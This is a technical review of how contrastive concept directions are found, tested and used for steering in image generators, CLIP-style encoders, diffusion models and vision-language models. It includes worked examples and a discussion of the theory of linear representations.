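# Contrastive concept directions in vision, multimodal and diffusion models

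## How a concept direction is found and used in image models

At each layer, a neural network turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, called activations. A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and inputs that share a property often lie towards the same side of that space. A concept direction is a vector in the space along which researchers assume one property varies, such as smiling or harmfulness. They find it by comparing examples that have the property with examples that lack it. They can then use it to measure how much of the property a new input has, or to steer the model, which means pushing its activations along the direction as it runs to change the output without changing the weights. Most recent work of this kind concerns language models. The same method applies to image generators, models that match pictures with text, and models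 that answer questions about pictures, but it is not obvious that it works equally well there.

Concept directions were used in image models before they were used in language models. Researchers already knew that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" in a space of word vectors. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried the same arithmetic on a network that draws faces from random vectors. A later tutorial, *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), gives the example of man with glasses minus man without glasses plus woman without glasses, which produces woman with glasses. Single vectors gave unstable results, and the arithmetic became reliable only when Radford and colleagues averaged three examples of each kind. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017),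 in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, brought the idea to image classifiers with concept activation vectors. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave the approach its current name and applied it to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking in language models, crediting the earlier vision work. Image researchers later borrowed from the language-model work. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, mention a 2024 study, inspired by language-model safety, that derived vectors to project out of an image generator. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026), on erasing concepts from recent image models, also cites the language-model steering papers.

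### The recipe

Finding a concept direction starts with a contrast set, which consists of two groups of inputs, or pairs of inputs, that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Wehner and colleagues prefer pairs because they keep other factors constant. If every smiling face in the set belongs to a woman and every neutral face to a man, the resulting direction will be entangled, meaning that it represents sex as well as smiling and moving along it will change both. Small sets are especially prone to this problem. Zou and colleagues found 5 to 128 examples enough for most of their language-model tasks, but a small fraction of their runs scored far below the average, which they attributed to samples that happened to share a superficial feature.

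Next the researcher runs every example through the model and stores the activations. The researcher has to choose which activations to use, because the model has many layers and each layer has a separate activation for each word of a text or each patch of an image. Researchers working on language models commonly use the activation at the last word or average over all the words. They also commonly store activations from every layer, compute a vector for each layer, and keep the one that works best in a test.

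The third step is to subtract the average activation of the negative group from that of the positive group, which gives the mean-difference vector *v*. With paired data, *v* equals the average of the differences within pairs. Zou and colleagues instead apply principal component analysis to the pair differences by default, which finds the line along which those differences vary most. Many others train a linear classifier and use its weights as the direction. Wehner and colleagues report that the line of greatest variance need not run from one group to the other, and that a classifier's weights give a direction but no natural length. The mean difference gives both a direction and a natural length, which partly explains why it has remained popular despite being so crude.

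To read a concept, one projects a new activation *a* onto the unit vector *u = v/‖v‖*, and the dot product *a · u* is the score. To intervene, one usually either adds the vector, *a′ = a + αv*, where *α* is the steering strength, or subtracts the activation's component along the direction, *a′ = a − (a · u)u*, which is called projection removal. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the projection-removal formula in a form that does not require a unit vector. After either intervention, the network continues from *a′* instead of *a*.

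### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only three numbers. Two smiling faces give the activations (5, 2, 3) and (3, 4, 5), and two neutral faces give (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2). The smiling faces average (4, 3, 4) and the neutral ones (2, 2, 2), so the mean-difference vector is *v* = (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and the unit vector is *u* = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The smiling faces score 6 and 6.67 along *u*, and the neutral faces score 3 and 3.67. The midpoint between the two groups' average scores, 4.83, will serve as a threshold.

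A new face now arrives with the activation (2, 3, 1). Its score is (4 + 3 + 2)/3 = 3, so it reads as neutral. The interventions do the following to it:

| Operation | Resulting activation | Score along *u* |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3, 1) | 3 |
| Add *v* at strength 1 | (4, 4, 3) | 6 |
| Add *v* at strength 2 | (6, 5, 5) | 9 |
| Projection removal | (0, 2, −1) | 0 |

At strength 1, the face enters the range of the smiling examples. At strength 2, it goes well past them into a region where the contrast set has no examples, so the result may not be a broader smile, or even a face. Adding the vector to a face that already smiles causes the same problem. Wehner and colleagues cite a finding that mean-difference vectors are good at moving negative examples to the positive side but badly damage performance on examples that were already positive.

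Projection removal sets the score to 0, but the neutral faces scored between 3 and 3.67, so the result is not the activation of an ordinary neutral face. Only an experiment can show whether a score of 0 works as "no smile" in the later layers. Both interventions preserve the part of the activation at right angles to *u*, which is (0, 2, −1) in every row of the table. The edit is therefore exact within this layer, but the later layers are not linear and can turn a shift purely along *u* into a change of hair or lighting.

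The effect of a given steering strength also depends on the length of the vector. If the example had used *u* instead of *v*, strength 1 would have raised the score only to 4, still on the neutral side. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) scales its vectors to length one, but much other work does not, so a strength of 2 in one paper cannot be compared directly with a strength of 2 in another. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses strengths from 0.5 to 4 for two of its methods and from 1 to 8 for a third. It reports results under fixed limits on how much the image changes, which allows a fairer comparison.

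### Four kinds of model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes pictures from random vectors, and the discriminator classifies pictures as real or generated. The space of those random vectors is called the latent space. The generator of Radford and colleagues takes 100 numbers as input and turns them into an image of 64 by 64 pixels through four layers of upsampling. The easiest place to add a concept vector is the input. The contrast set then consists of latent vectors, which a person or an attribute classifier sorts by the images they produce. The later face-editing method InterFaceGAN uses a classifier. Radford and colleagues built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, and adding portions of it to random samples reliably changed the pose. They also intervened inside the generator.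 They marked 52 windows by hand in a batch of 150 generated bedrooms, fitted a classifier to a late layer, and switched off the 200 feature maps that the classifier associated with windows. The generator mostly replaced the windows with other things, such as doors and mirrors, and image quality fell somewhat. This method is less selective than projection removal because it deletes 200 whole channels instead of one direction.

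CLIP, the best-known dual encoder, doesn't generate anything. One of its networks encodes images, another encodes texts, and training places matching images and texts close together in a joint embedding space. Users score how well a caption fits a picture by how close their embeddings are. A contrast set can consist of labelled images or of caption pairs that differ by a word, but it should not mix the two. CLIP-style models place images and texts of the same content at a systematic offset, called the modality gap, so subtracting captions from pictures would capture that offset along with the concept. A concept vector can be added in the layers of either encoder or to the finished embedding. This changes how captions or images are ranked, or changes the picture if a generator takes the embedding as input. Concept directions are more often used to read concepts than to steer the model. Zou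 and colleagues took 512 images from a set of cartoon faces and extracted a direction in CLIP from neutral to each of six emotions. On 128 test images, accuracy ranged from 60.9% for disgust to 74.2% for happiness. These accuracies are modest, especially since they come from the best of 12 layers.

Diffusion models turn pure noise into a picture over a series of denoising steps. At each step the network receives the current noisy image and an encoding of the user's prompt, and predicts the noise to remove. Flow models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, work in much the same way but predict a velocity, the direction and rate at which the noisy image should move towards a finished one. A U-Net compresses the image down to a narrow middle layer and expands it again, and the activations at the narrowest point, known as the h-space, are an obvious place to add a vector. A diffusion transformer cuts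 the image into patches and passes them through a stack of blocks of equal width, so it has no such bottleneck, and the researcher must pick a block. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 the blocks carry an image stream and a text stream, and a vector can be added to either. It can also be added to the encoded prompt before the image network runs. Unlike with a GAN, the researcher must also choose the denoising steps at which to add the vector. The usual contrast is a pair of prompts, such as "a person" and "a smiling person", though labelled images also work. The starting noise determines much of the picture, so a fair test holds it fixed. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* pairs each steered image with an unsteered one from the same prompt and noise.

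*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) describes the common design of vision-language models (VLMs), which produce text. A vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of visual tokens, a connector converts these into a format the language model can use, and the language model reads them along with the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time. A steering vector can be added to any of the three parts. Shi and colleagues add theirs to the image tokens at one layer of the language model, while VTI, an earlier method they discuss, steers both the image encoder and the text decoder. Contrast sets vary more for VLMs than for the other models. Some pair an intact photograph with a corrupted copy, on the idea that the difference isolates what the model takes from the picture. Others pair accurate captions with captions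 that contain an object hallucination, a mention of something that is not in the image. For safety work, the groups are requests the model refuses and requests it answers, and the mean difference between them is the refusal direction. The model's own responses determine which group each request falls into, so the vector depends on how that model happened to respond.

### Three claims about linearity

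The recipe is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately linear, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. Bartoszcze and colleagues judge the evidence to be much better for the weak version. The two versions differ in how many concepts are linear. What it means for a concept to be linear is a separate question, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. For image models, it helps to distinguish three claims: that a concept is separable, that adding its vector produces it, and that a straight path passes through its intermediate states.

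A concept is separable if a flat boundary divides the activations of examples with it from those of examples without it. The evidence for this is a linear classifier's accuracy on examples that were not used to find the boundary. New examples are needed because, with many dimensions and few points, a flat boundary can fit almost any labelling. A plane would have correctly divided the four faces in the worked example whatever their labels. Good accuracy on new examples is evidence only of correlation, as Zou and colleagues stress. The boundary may follow a property that merely accompanies the concept, and the later layers may not use the information.

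Showing that the vector produces the concept requires adding it and comparing the outputs with and without it. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* tests directions this way after first obtaining them by classification. The model describes an image in which, for example, something faces left. It then describes the same image, under the same prompt, while the vector pushes the activations from "left" towards "right". If the description changes accordingly, the direction has a causal effect on the output. In an image generator, the comparison must also check whatever should have stayed the same, since an entangled direction can add a smile but also alter the face. Zou and colleagues would also remove the direction to see whether the concept disappears, then restore it to see whether the concept returns. Successful steering at some location does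 not show that the model stores the concept there, because Wehner and colleagues cite work in which edits optimised at random places in a language model were also very effective.

The third claim, traversability, is that moving along one straight direction passes through a concept's natural intermediate states. This can fail even when the other two claims hold. Suppose a model places young faces at (1, 0), old faces at (0, 1), and the ages between them along the quarter circle joining those points. A straight line separates young from old perfectly, and adding the vector (−1, 1) moves a young face exactly to the position of an old one. But adding half that vector leads to (0.5, 0.5), while middle age lies at about (0.71, 0.71). At the halfway point, the generator may produce something odd or a face of no particular age. Testing traversability therefore requires examples of the intermediate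 states, which a contrast set with two groups lacks.

A smooth transition between generated images does not show that the stages come in the right order, or that the halfway image has half of the property being changed. Radford and colleagues moved in straight lines between random points in their model's latent space and got a plausible bedroom at every stage, including a sequence in which a blank wall slowly gained a giant window. This shows only that the generator has no sudden gaps along those lines. For ordered concepts in text-to-image models, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that in general a single direction is not enough and a straight line is only a local approximation. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports curved concept geometry in language models too, in tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

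## Theory: when a visual concept should be a straight direction

Nobody designs CLIP or diffusion models to represent concepts such as redness or smiling as straight directions, so if they do, something in the training or the task must produce the pattern. Researchers have tried to derive it from the way CLIP assigns probabilities to captions, from the ability to recognise new combinations of familiar things, and from the mathematics of diffusion. Another group has argued that the same additive structure prevents CLIP from representing some scenes correctly. Each result depends on assumptions, some of which fail for ordinary concepts.

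### Captions as sums of factors

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, start from composite concepts. A composite concept is a tuple with one value for each of several factors, such as (red, cube) for the factors colour and object. CLIP's text encoder turns a caption for each tuple into a vector. The set of vectors is decomposable if every one of them is a sum of a common mean and one vector per factor value:

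*u*(red, cube) = *u*₀ + *u*(red) + *u*(cube)

The colour vectors must sum to zero, and so must the object vectors, to make the decomposition unique. The decomposition exists exactly when changing "red" to "blue" shifts the caption's vector by the same amount and in the same direction whatever the object. Anyone who uses a single direction for a colour is assuming this.

The vectors come from simple averages. The common mean *u*₀ is the average of all the caption vectors, and *u*(red) is the average of the captions that contain "red", minus *u*₀. Suppose four captions have these two-dimensional vectors:

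| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | (4, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Sphere | (4, 1) | (2, 1) |

The mean is (3, 2). Subtracting it from the average of the red captions, (4, 2), gives *u*(red) = (1, 0). The same subtraction gives *u*(blue) = (−1, 0), *u*(cube) = (0, 1) and *u*(sphere) = (0, −1). Adding *u*(red) and *u*(cube) to the mean gives (4, 3), the position of the red cube. The difference *u*(red) − *u*(blue) = (2, 0) is the mean-difference vector for a contrast set that pairs each red caption with its blue counterpart.

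Real embeddings do not fit this pattern exactly, but the averages give the closest decomposable set in the least-squares sense. Trager and colleagues call the resulting vectors "ideal words" because they differ from the embeddings of the actual words. The approximation discards whatever is specific to a particular combination, such as the meaning "green house" has beyond its separate words. Trager and colleagues computed ideal words by averaging over captions with five colours and four objects. When they gave Stable Diffusion the sum for "green" and "house", it generated houses that were green in colour.

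There is reason to expect CLIP's caption vectors to be approximately additive, because the model treats the log probability of a caption and an image occurring together as the dot product of their vectors plus a constant, and logarithms turn products into sums. Trager and colleagues prove that, if the image vectors span the whole space, caption vectors decompose into sums of factor vectors if and only if the factors, such as colour and object, are conditionally independent given any image. For someone who can already see the picture, learning that the caption contains "red" must give no further clue to whether it contains "car", which is reasonable for a photograph of one car. A weaker condition is enough for classification. If the most likely colour for an image is the same whichever object the caption names, and the most likely object is the same whichever colour it names, the additive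 approximation picks the same caption as the original vectors.

Trager and colleagues tested the approximation on two image collections, MIT-States and UT Zappos, whose labels pair an attribute with an object. CLIP usually classifies such images by comparing each one with a caption for every possible pair. For MIT-States, this takes 28,175 caption vectors, compared with only 360 ideal words. The table also includes a baseline that embeds the attribute and the object in separate captions.

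| Dataset | Label vectors | Pair correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Full pair captions | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States | Separate real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States | Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos | Full pair captions | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT Zappos | Separate real words | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT Zappos | Ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

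The sums therefore do about as well as the vectors they replace, and on MIT-States they do better. But no method gets more than about one pair in eight right, so these tests are weak evidence about how well CLIP represents the combinations.

Averaging can also remove an unwanted factor. CLIP's accuracy at telling landbirds from waterbirds drops when the bird appears against the wrong background. Averaging each bird's caption vectors over land and water backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 45.3% to 64.6%, though an existing debiasing method reached 68.8%. In telling blond from dark hair, with sex as the unwanted factor, averaging raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 83.9% but lowered average accuracy by about two points.

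The retrieval test, which is the closest to steering, was to find a picture of a particular garment from a sentence about it and five example photographs. For a shirt, Trager and colleagues embedded the sentence with the plain word "shirt", subtracted the average image vector of shirts in general, and added the average image vector of the five examples. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right picture always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. Their method scored 37.0, against 28.4 for PALAVRA, a method that trains new word tokens for each garment. Without the subtraction, the score fell to 22.1. Subtracting one average of image vectors from another cancels the modality gap that a single average would carry, so a vector computed entirely from pictures could usefully shift a sentence's embedding.

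### Deriving linearity from generalisation

Conditional independence may or may not hold in a given model. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start instead from what people want a model to do. Training data contain many pictures of a cat on a person and hardly any of a person on a cat, yet a model should recognise the person in both. This ability to handle new combinations of familiar concepts is called compositional generalisation. Uselis and colleagues take a fixed image encoder and suppose that someone trains linear classifiers on its embeddings, one for each concept, using only some of the possible combinations. They set out three desiderata:

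- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concept values, there is some region of the space that the classifiers assign to that combination.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any valid subset of combinations classify all the combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different valid subsets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem covers concepts with two values each and classifiers trained by gradient descent with the standard cross-entropy loss. It allows two definitions of a valid training subset. The first includes every subset of a size just over half of all combinations, which guarantees that both values of each concept appear. The second uses a single starting combination plus one more for each concept, with only that concept changed. With three concepts there are eight combinations, so a subset contains five of them under the first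 definition and four under the second. If all three desiderata hold, each embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept value, and the difference vectors of different concepts must be at right angles to each other. The table of cubes and spheres has both properties, since the colour difference is (2, 0) and the shape difference is (0, 2). Uselis and colleagues also prove that this geometry is sufficient for the desiderata in the same setting.

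The proof uses the known result that, when a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. Only the examples nearest to that boundary determine where it lies. Stability requires the boundary to stay the same when the training subset changes, which forces every example to sit exactly at the margin. All red objects therefore lie at the same distance from the colour boundary, whatever their shape. Changing an object from red to blue must then move its embedding straight across the colour boundary by a fixed amount. Since that move cannot alter the shape reading, the colour and shape directions must be perpendicular.

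This arrangement would be ideal for steering, because moving along one concept direction would leave the linear readings of all the others unchanged. It requires at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, however many values each concept has. But stability is a very strong requirement. Classifiers trained on different subsets could all give the right labels and still differ in their probabilities. Such a model would generalise well in the ordinary sense without having to satisfy the theorem's conclusion. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and note that real encoders are trained once, on one dataset, while the theorem concerns repeated retraining of classifiers on a fixed encoder.

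Real encoders have some of the predicted structure. Uselis and colleagues tested models from the CLIP family, the similar SigLIP family, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone, on datasets with known combinations of properties such as shape, size, colour and position. They computed a vector for each value by averaging, as Trager and colleagues had done, then measured how much of the variation in the embeddings was explained by sums of these vectors, within the part of the space that the classifiers use. The explained share was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect fit, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The models came closer to the predicted orthogonality. The average cosine similarity between directions for different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an encoder with random weights, so high dimensionality alone does not explain the near-orthogonality.

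Encoders with more additive embeddings also did better on new combinations. This pattern held on all three datasets that Uselis and colleagues plotted. In their main experiment, they trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. The result is a correlation across models, and better training could improve additivity and accuracy separately, but it is also what we would expect if the theorem applied approximately.

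### Binding and the limits of a single vector

A tuple such as (red, cube) describes one object. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their tuples do not capture binding, which is how attributes attach to objects when there are several. Additive embeddings represent binding badly. Suppose the vector for a scene is the sum of the vectors for its objects. Using the table above, "red cube and blue sphere" gets (4, 3) + (2, 1) = (6, 4), and "blue cube and red sphere" gets (2, 3) + (4, 1) = (6, 4). Scaling both to length one, as CLIP does, leaves them identical. Each scene is twice the mean plus *u*(red), *u*(blue), *u*(cube) and *u*(sphere), so the sum does not show which colour went with which shape.

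Moving the red sphere from (4, 1) to (4, 2) would put the second scene at (6, 5) and solve the problem. But changing red to blue would then shift a cube by (−2, 0) and a sphere by (−2, −1), so colour would no longer have a single direction. If scene vectors are sums of object vectors, a model can distinguish the two pairings only to the extent that its object vectors differ from the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

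If the embeddings of the four single-object captions are additive, then for any image vector, the scores of "red cube" and "blue sphere" have the same sum as the scores of "blue cube" and "red sphere". The model therefore cannot rank both true captions above both false ones for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, however it embeds the picture. The independence condition of Trager and colleagues also fails for this picture, because knowing that a correct caption begins with "red" determines which object it names.

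In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) make a more general impossibility argument about this problem. They consider any space in which images and texts are unit vectors and cosine similarity measures how well they match, and they set four conditions that an ideal space must meet.

| Condition | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Concept categorization | An image matches the name of an object it contains better than the name of an absent object. Images of the same object with different attributes or locations are closer to each other than to images of a different object. |
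| 2. Attribute binding | Images of an object with different attributes have different embeddings. An image of an object with a given attribute is closer to that attribute's text than an image of the object with another attribute. Images with the same objects and attributes in different pairings have different embeddings. |
| 3. Spatial relationship | Images that differ in an object's location, or in the relation between two objects, have different embeddings. Images that share a location or relation are closer than images that do not. |
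| 4. Negation | The text "not *x*" is less similar to "*x*" than to any other text. An image of *x* matches "not *x*" worse than it matches another text. "Not *x*" and "not *y*" are more similar to each other than "*x*" and "*y*" are. |

Kang and colleagues claim in their abstract that no such space can satisfy any two of these conditions at once. They prove only that a space that satisfies the first condition cannot satisfy any of the other three.

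Kang and colleagues begin their proof for binding by defining the best position for an image of two objects as the one that maximises similarity to those two objects minus similarity to all the others. If the vectors for all objects roughly sum to zero, this position is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length one. They represent an object with an attribute as mostly the object's vector, plus a small multiple of the attribute's text vector. When each attribute suits both objects equally well, as red and black suit a car and a ball, its multiple is the same for both objects, so swapping the attributes leaves the sum unchanged.

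The contradiction depends on two assumptions beyond the conditions in the table. Each embedding must sit at the single best position, and each attribute must shift every object in the same way. Without these assumptions, many positions satisfy the inequalities in the first condition. Moving one of the two scene vectors very slightly would keep those inequalities true and make the two scenes differ, which is all that the binding condition requires. Kang and colleagues relaxed the second assumption in a simulation by adding random noise to the shifts, and the similarity between the two scenes stayed close to 1. A similarity just below 1 still satisfies the binding condition as written, but a model that places two scenes at nearly the same position is likely to confuse them.

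The other two proofs use the same kind of optimisation. For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues compare a picture with two others, one that shares its objects' location and one that shares the relation between its objects. The picture's embedding should be close to both of theirs, but the position-related parts of those two embeddings point in opposite directions, so moving towards one means moving away from the other. For negation, the best embedding for "not *x*" is directly opposite that of *x*. Reversing two vectors does not change the angle between them, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", even though many pictures fit both negated captions.

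CLIP does have trouble with these tasks. Two versions of it scored 22.2% and 20.2% on CLEVR-bind, a test of matching attributes to objects, and 31.9% and 30.5% on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations. Guessing would give 25% on both. Kang and colleagues kept CLIP's encoders but compared every word token with every image patch, and trained a small network to score the resulting grid. Their best version scored 39.9% on CLEVR-bind and 63.7% on WhatsUp, so the encoders evidently hold information about layout that is hard to recover from the two final vectors. Fine-tuning CLIP itself on the synthetic part of the training data left it at 25.5% on WhatsUp. This fits the theory, but it was one small training run, and a better one might succeed.

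A direction for redness can at best measure how much red is in the whole picture. Identifying which object is red requires more than adding up separate directions for colours and shapes.

### Concepts in the score of an image generator

Diffusion models give a different reason to expect additivity. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) work with the score in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*. The score is the gradient of log *p*(*y* | *x*) with respect to the image *y*, where *x* is the prompt. It points in the direction that most rapidly increases the image's probability under the prompt. A diffusion model already computes the score, because its noise prediction is equivalent to the score up to a factor that depends on the denoising step. The score varies from image to image, so a prompt corresponds to a function of the image instead of a single vector.

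Wang and colleagues prove that two concepts contribute separate, additive parts to the score if the image is causally separable with respect to them. That is, one part of the image's content depends only on the first concept, another depends only on the second, and the rest depends on neither. The probability of the image is then a product of separate terms, so the score, which is the gradient of the log probability, is a sum. Each concept therefore has its own subspace, a set of directions in which changes affect only that concept.

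The condition fails when the appearance of one concept depends on another. Wang and colleagues give the example of sex and species. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of an image represents maleness independently of the animal. They computed a sex direction from the prompts "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and tried to use it to change the sex of a nurse in a portrait, but this failed. Age and sex may interact more weakly in human faces, since baldness is a sign of age mostly in men.

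To find a concept's subspace, Wang and colleagues write prompts that differ only in the concept and subtract their scores. "A man" and "a woman" give one direction for sex. A concept with *L* distinct values needs at most *L* − 1 directions, and for artistic style they used prompts with 28 different styles. If *P* is the projection onto the subspace, the edit is

*s*(edited) = (*I* − *P*) *s*(original prompt) + *P* *s*(new prompt)

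where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Unlike projection removal, this edit replaces the concept's component with the one that another prompt produces. Stable Diffusion draws "a portrait of a mathematician" almost always as a man. Replacing the sex component with the one from "a person" produced both men and women.

Wang and colleagues tested concept algebra on 49 unlikely combinations of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. Ten raters judged which of three methods best kept the subject while showing the style. They preferred concept algebra 47.6% of the time, ordinary prompting 16.2%, and adding the style's score without a projection 16.4%. In the remaining 19.8%, they found all three bad. Concept algebra's lead over the method without a projection suggests that restricting the edit to the concept's subspace matters.

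The usual recipe of adding the same vector for every image and denoising step requires an extra assumption that this theorem does not cover. Wang and colleagues recompute the subspace for each noisy image at each step, and the theory requires causal separability at every noise level. The proof does not imply that the direction for smiling is the same at the first step as at the last, or the same for two different faces.

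### Intermediate states

These theorems mostly concern separability and how concepts combine. None guarantees traversability, a straight path through a concept's intermediate states. Uselis and colleagues prove their main theorem for concepts with two values, where straightness is trivial because any two points lie on a line. When they extend the geometry to concepts with more values, they require different concepts to be perpendicular but don't restrict how the values of one concept are arranged. For example, the earlier quarter circle of ages, with hair colour varying at right angles to it, would be perfectly additive and orthogonal but not traversable. In the encoders they measured, capturing an ordered or continuous concept took up to four dimensions, though often two or fewer, whereas a straight line would need only one.

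Trager and colleagues' decomposition leaves the same freedom, because each value gets its own vector and nothing requires the vector for "medium" to lie between those for "small" and "large". Wang and colleagues tried a midpoint by averaging the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". They used the average as the sex component of a portrait of a nurse and got androgynous figures instead of a mixture of men and women. This happens because the average of two scores is the score of a distribution proportional to the geometric mean of the two original distributions, which is high only for images that fit both prompts reasonably well. An image that fits both "young" and "old" reasonably well need not show a middle-aged person.

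## Reading experiments on image classifiers and image-text embeddings

The simplest check on a concept direction is whether it measures the concept in new images. This doesn't require an image generator, so researchers have done much of this testing on image classifiers, which assign a picture to a class such as "zebra", and on CLIP.

### Concept activation vectors

To find a concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes, Kim and colleagues collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, run both through the network, and train a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side. Stripes need not be one of the network's classes, and a few pictures can be enough. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine and found that "arms" mattered more than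 other concepts to the class "dumbbell".

Separating the two groups accurately shows that the layer contains information about stripes. Kim and colleagues' test, called TCAV (testing with CAVs), measures whether the score for a class responds to that information. Let *h*(*a*) be the network's zebra score when the layer has activation *a*, and let *v* be the CAV scaled to length one. The directional derivative

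*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves towards "striped". It describes steering at a vanishingly small strength. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive, so a score of 0.9 means that a tiny step towards stripes would raise the zebra score for 90% of them. The size of the effect does not count, and a concept that barely matters can score 1 if it helps slightly in every picture.

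Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, against different random pictures and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of the GoogLeNet classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test eliminated it. The test cannot eliminate an unintended feature that all the concept pictures share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the executives in the example pictures wore suits.

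They also checked TCAV against a separate estimate of what a network relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom, varying how often the word matched the picture. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to estimate how much it relied on the image. For cabs, the image mattered more than the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores followed both patterns. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a classification, identified the more important concept only 52% of the time. TCAV can evidently measure what a network uses, although a printed word and a photograph of a cab are unusually easy to tell apart.

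### Vectors that pick up other features

A classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the concept even when it classifies perfectly. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is stripes plus brightness, where stripes is 1 if the picture has stripes and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives stripes exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture changes the activations by (1, 0). The mean-difference vector is also (1, 0) if the pictures with and without stripes are equally bright on average.

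Suppose the score for some class depends only on the second number. Stripes have no effect on this class, and the derivative along (1, 0) is correctly zero. The derivative along (1, −1) is negative for every picture. The TCAV score is then 0, which wrongly suggests that stripes always lower the class score, and retraining 500 times would give the same result.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, showed that this happens in real networks. Their alternative predicts each activation from the label, rather than the label from the activations. With two labels, the result is the mean-difference vector. They tested both kinds of vector on skin photographs with an added timestamp, hand X-rays with altered brightness, and synthetic birds with interchangeable parts. They could produce the same image with and without the concept, so they took the change in activation as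 the true direction. In every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, on all three datasets, the mean difference was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights were, though the classifier was better at separating the groups. The comparison favors the mean difference because the true direction is itself a difference of activations, but that direction is also the one needed to add the concept.

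The choice also matters when researchers use the vector to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had learned to associate the timestamp with melanoma, penalising sensitivity along the concept vector. Using the mean difference reduced the share of the evidence for VGG16's decisions that lay on the timestamp from 0.62 to 0.26, while using four kinds of classifier reduced it only to between 0.54 and 0.60. None of the methods changed this share much in ResNet18. The mean difference did raise ResNet18's accuracy on pictures with a misleading timestamp from 54% to 73%, but it lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%.

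The mean difference also picks up any other feature that differs on average between the two sets of pictures. If the striped pictures in the example are brighter by 0.5 on average, the vector becomes (1.5, 0.5), which mixes stripes with brightness. The classifier still finds (1, −1) and reads stripes exactly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) argues that classifiers can learn to rely less on a misleading feature when the data are diverse enough to make it less predictive. Without such data, a horse detector may really be detecting pasture. When the paper tested directions on groups of pictures without the usual background, accuracy dropped significantly for every method. Pahde and colleagues also think a classifier may be better for detecting a concept. The mean difference is preferable for measuring or causing a concept's effect, but only with a well-matched contrast set.

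### The modality gap

With CLIP, a researcher can build the contrast set from images or captions. The first obstacle to getting the same vector from both is the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in two completely separate regions, even when the model's weights are random. It explains that each encoder's outputs fall within a narrow cone, whose position depends on the random starting weights, and that training to match images with texts preserves the separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) disputes this explanation. In a simulation without the supposed causes, a gap still existed at the end of training, which suggests that the training objective itself produces it.

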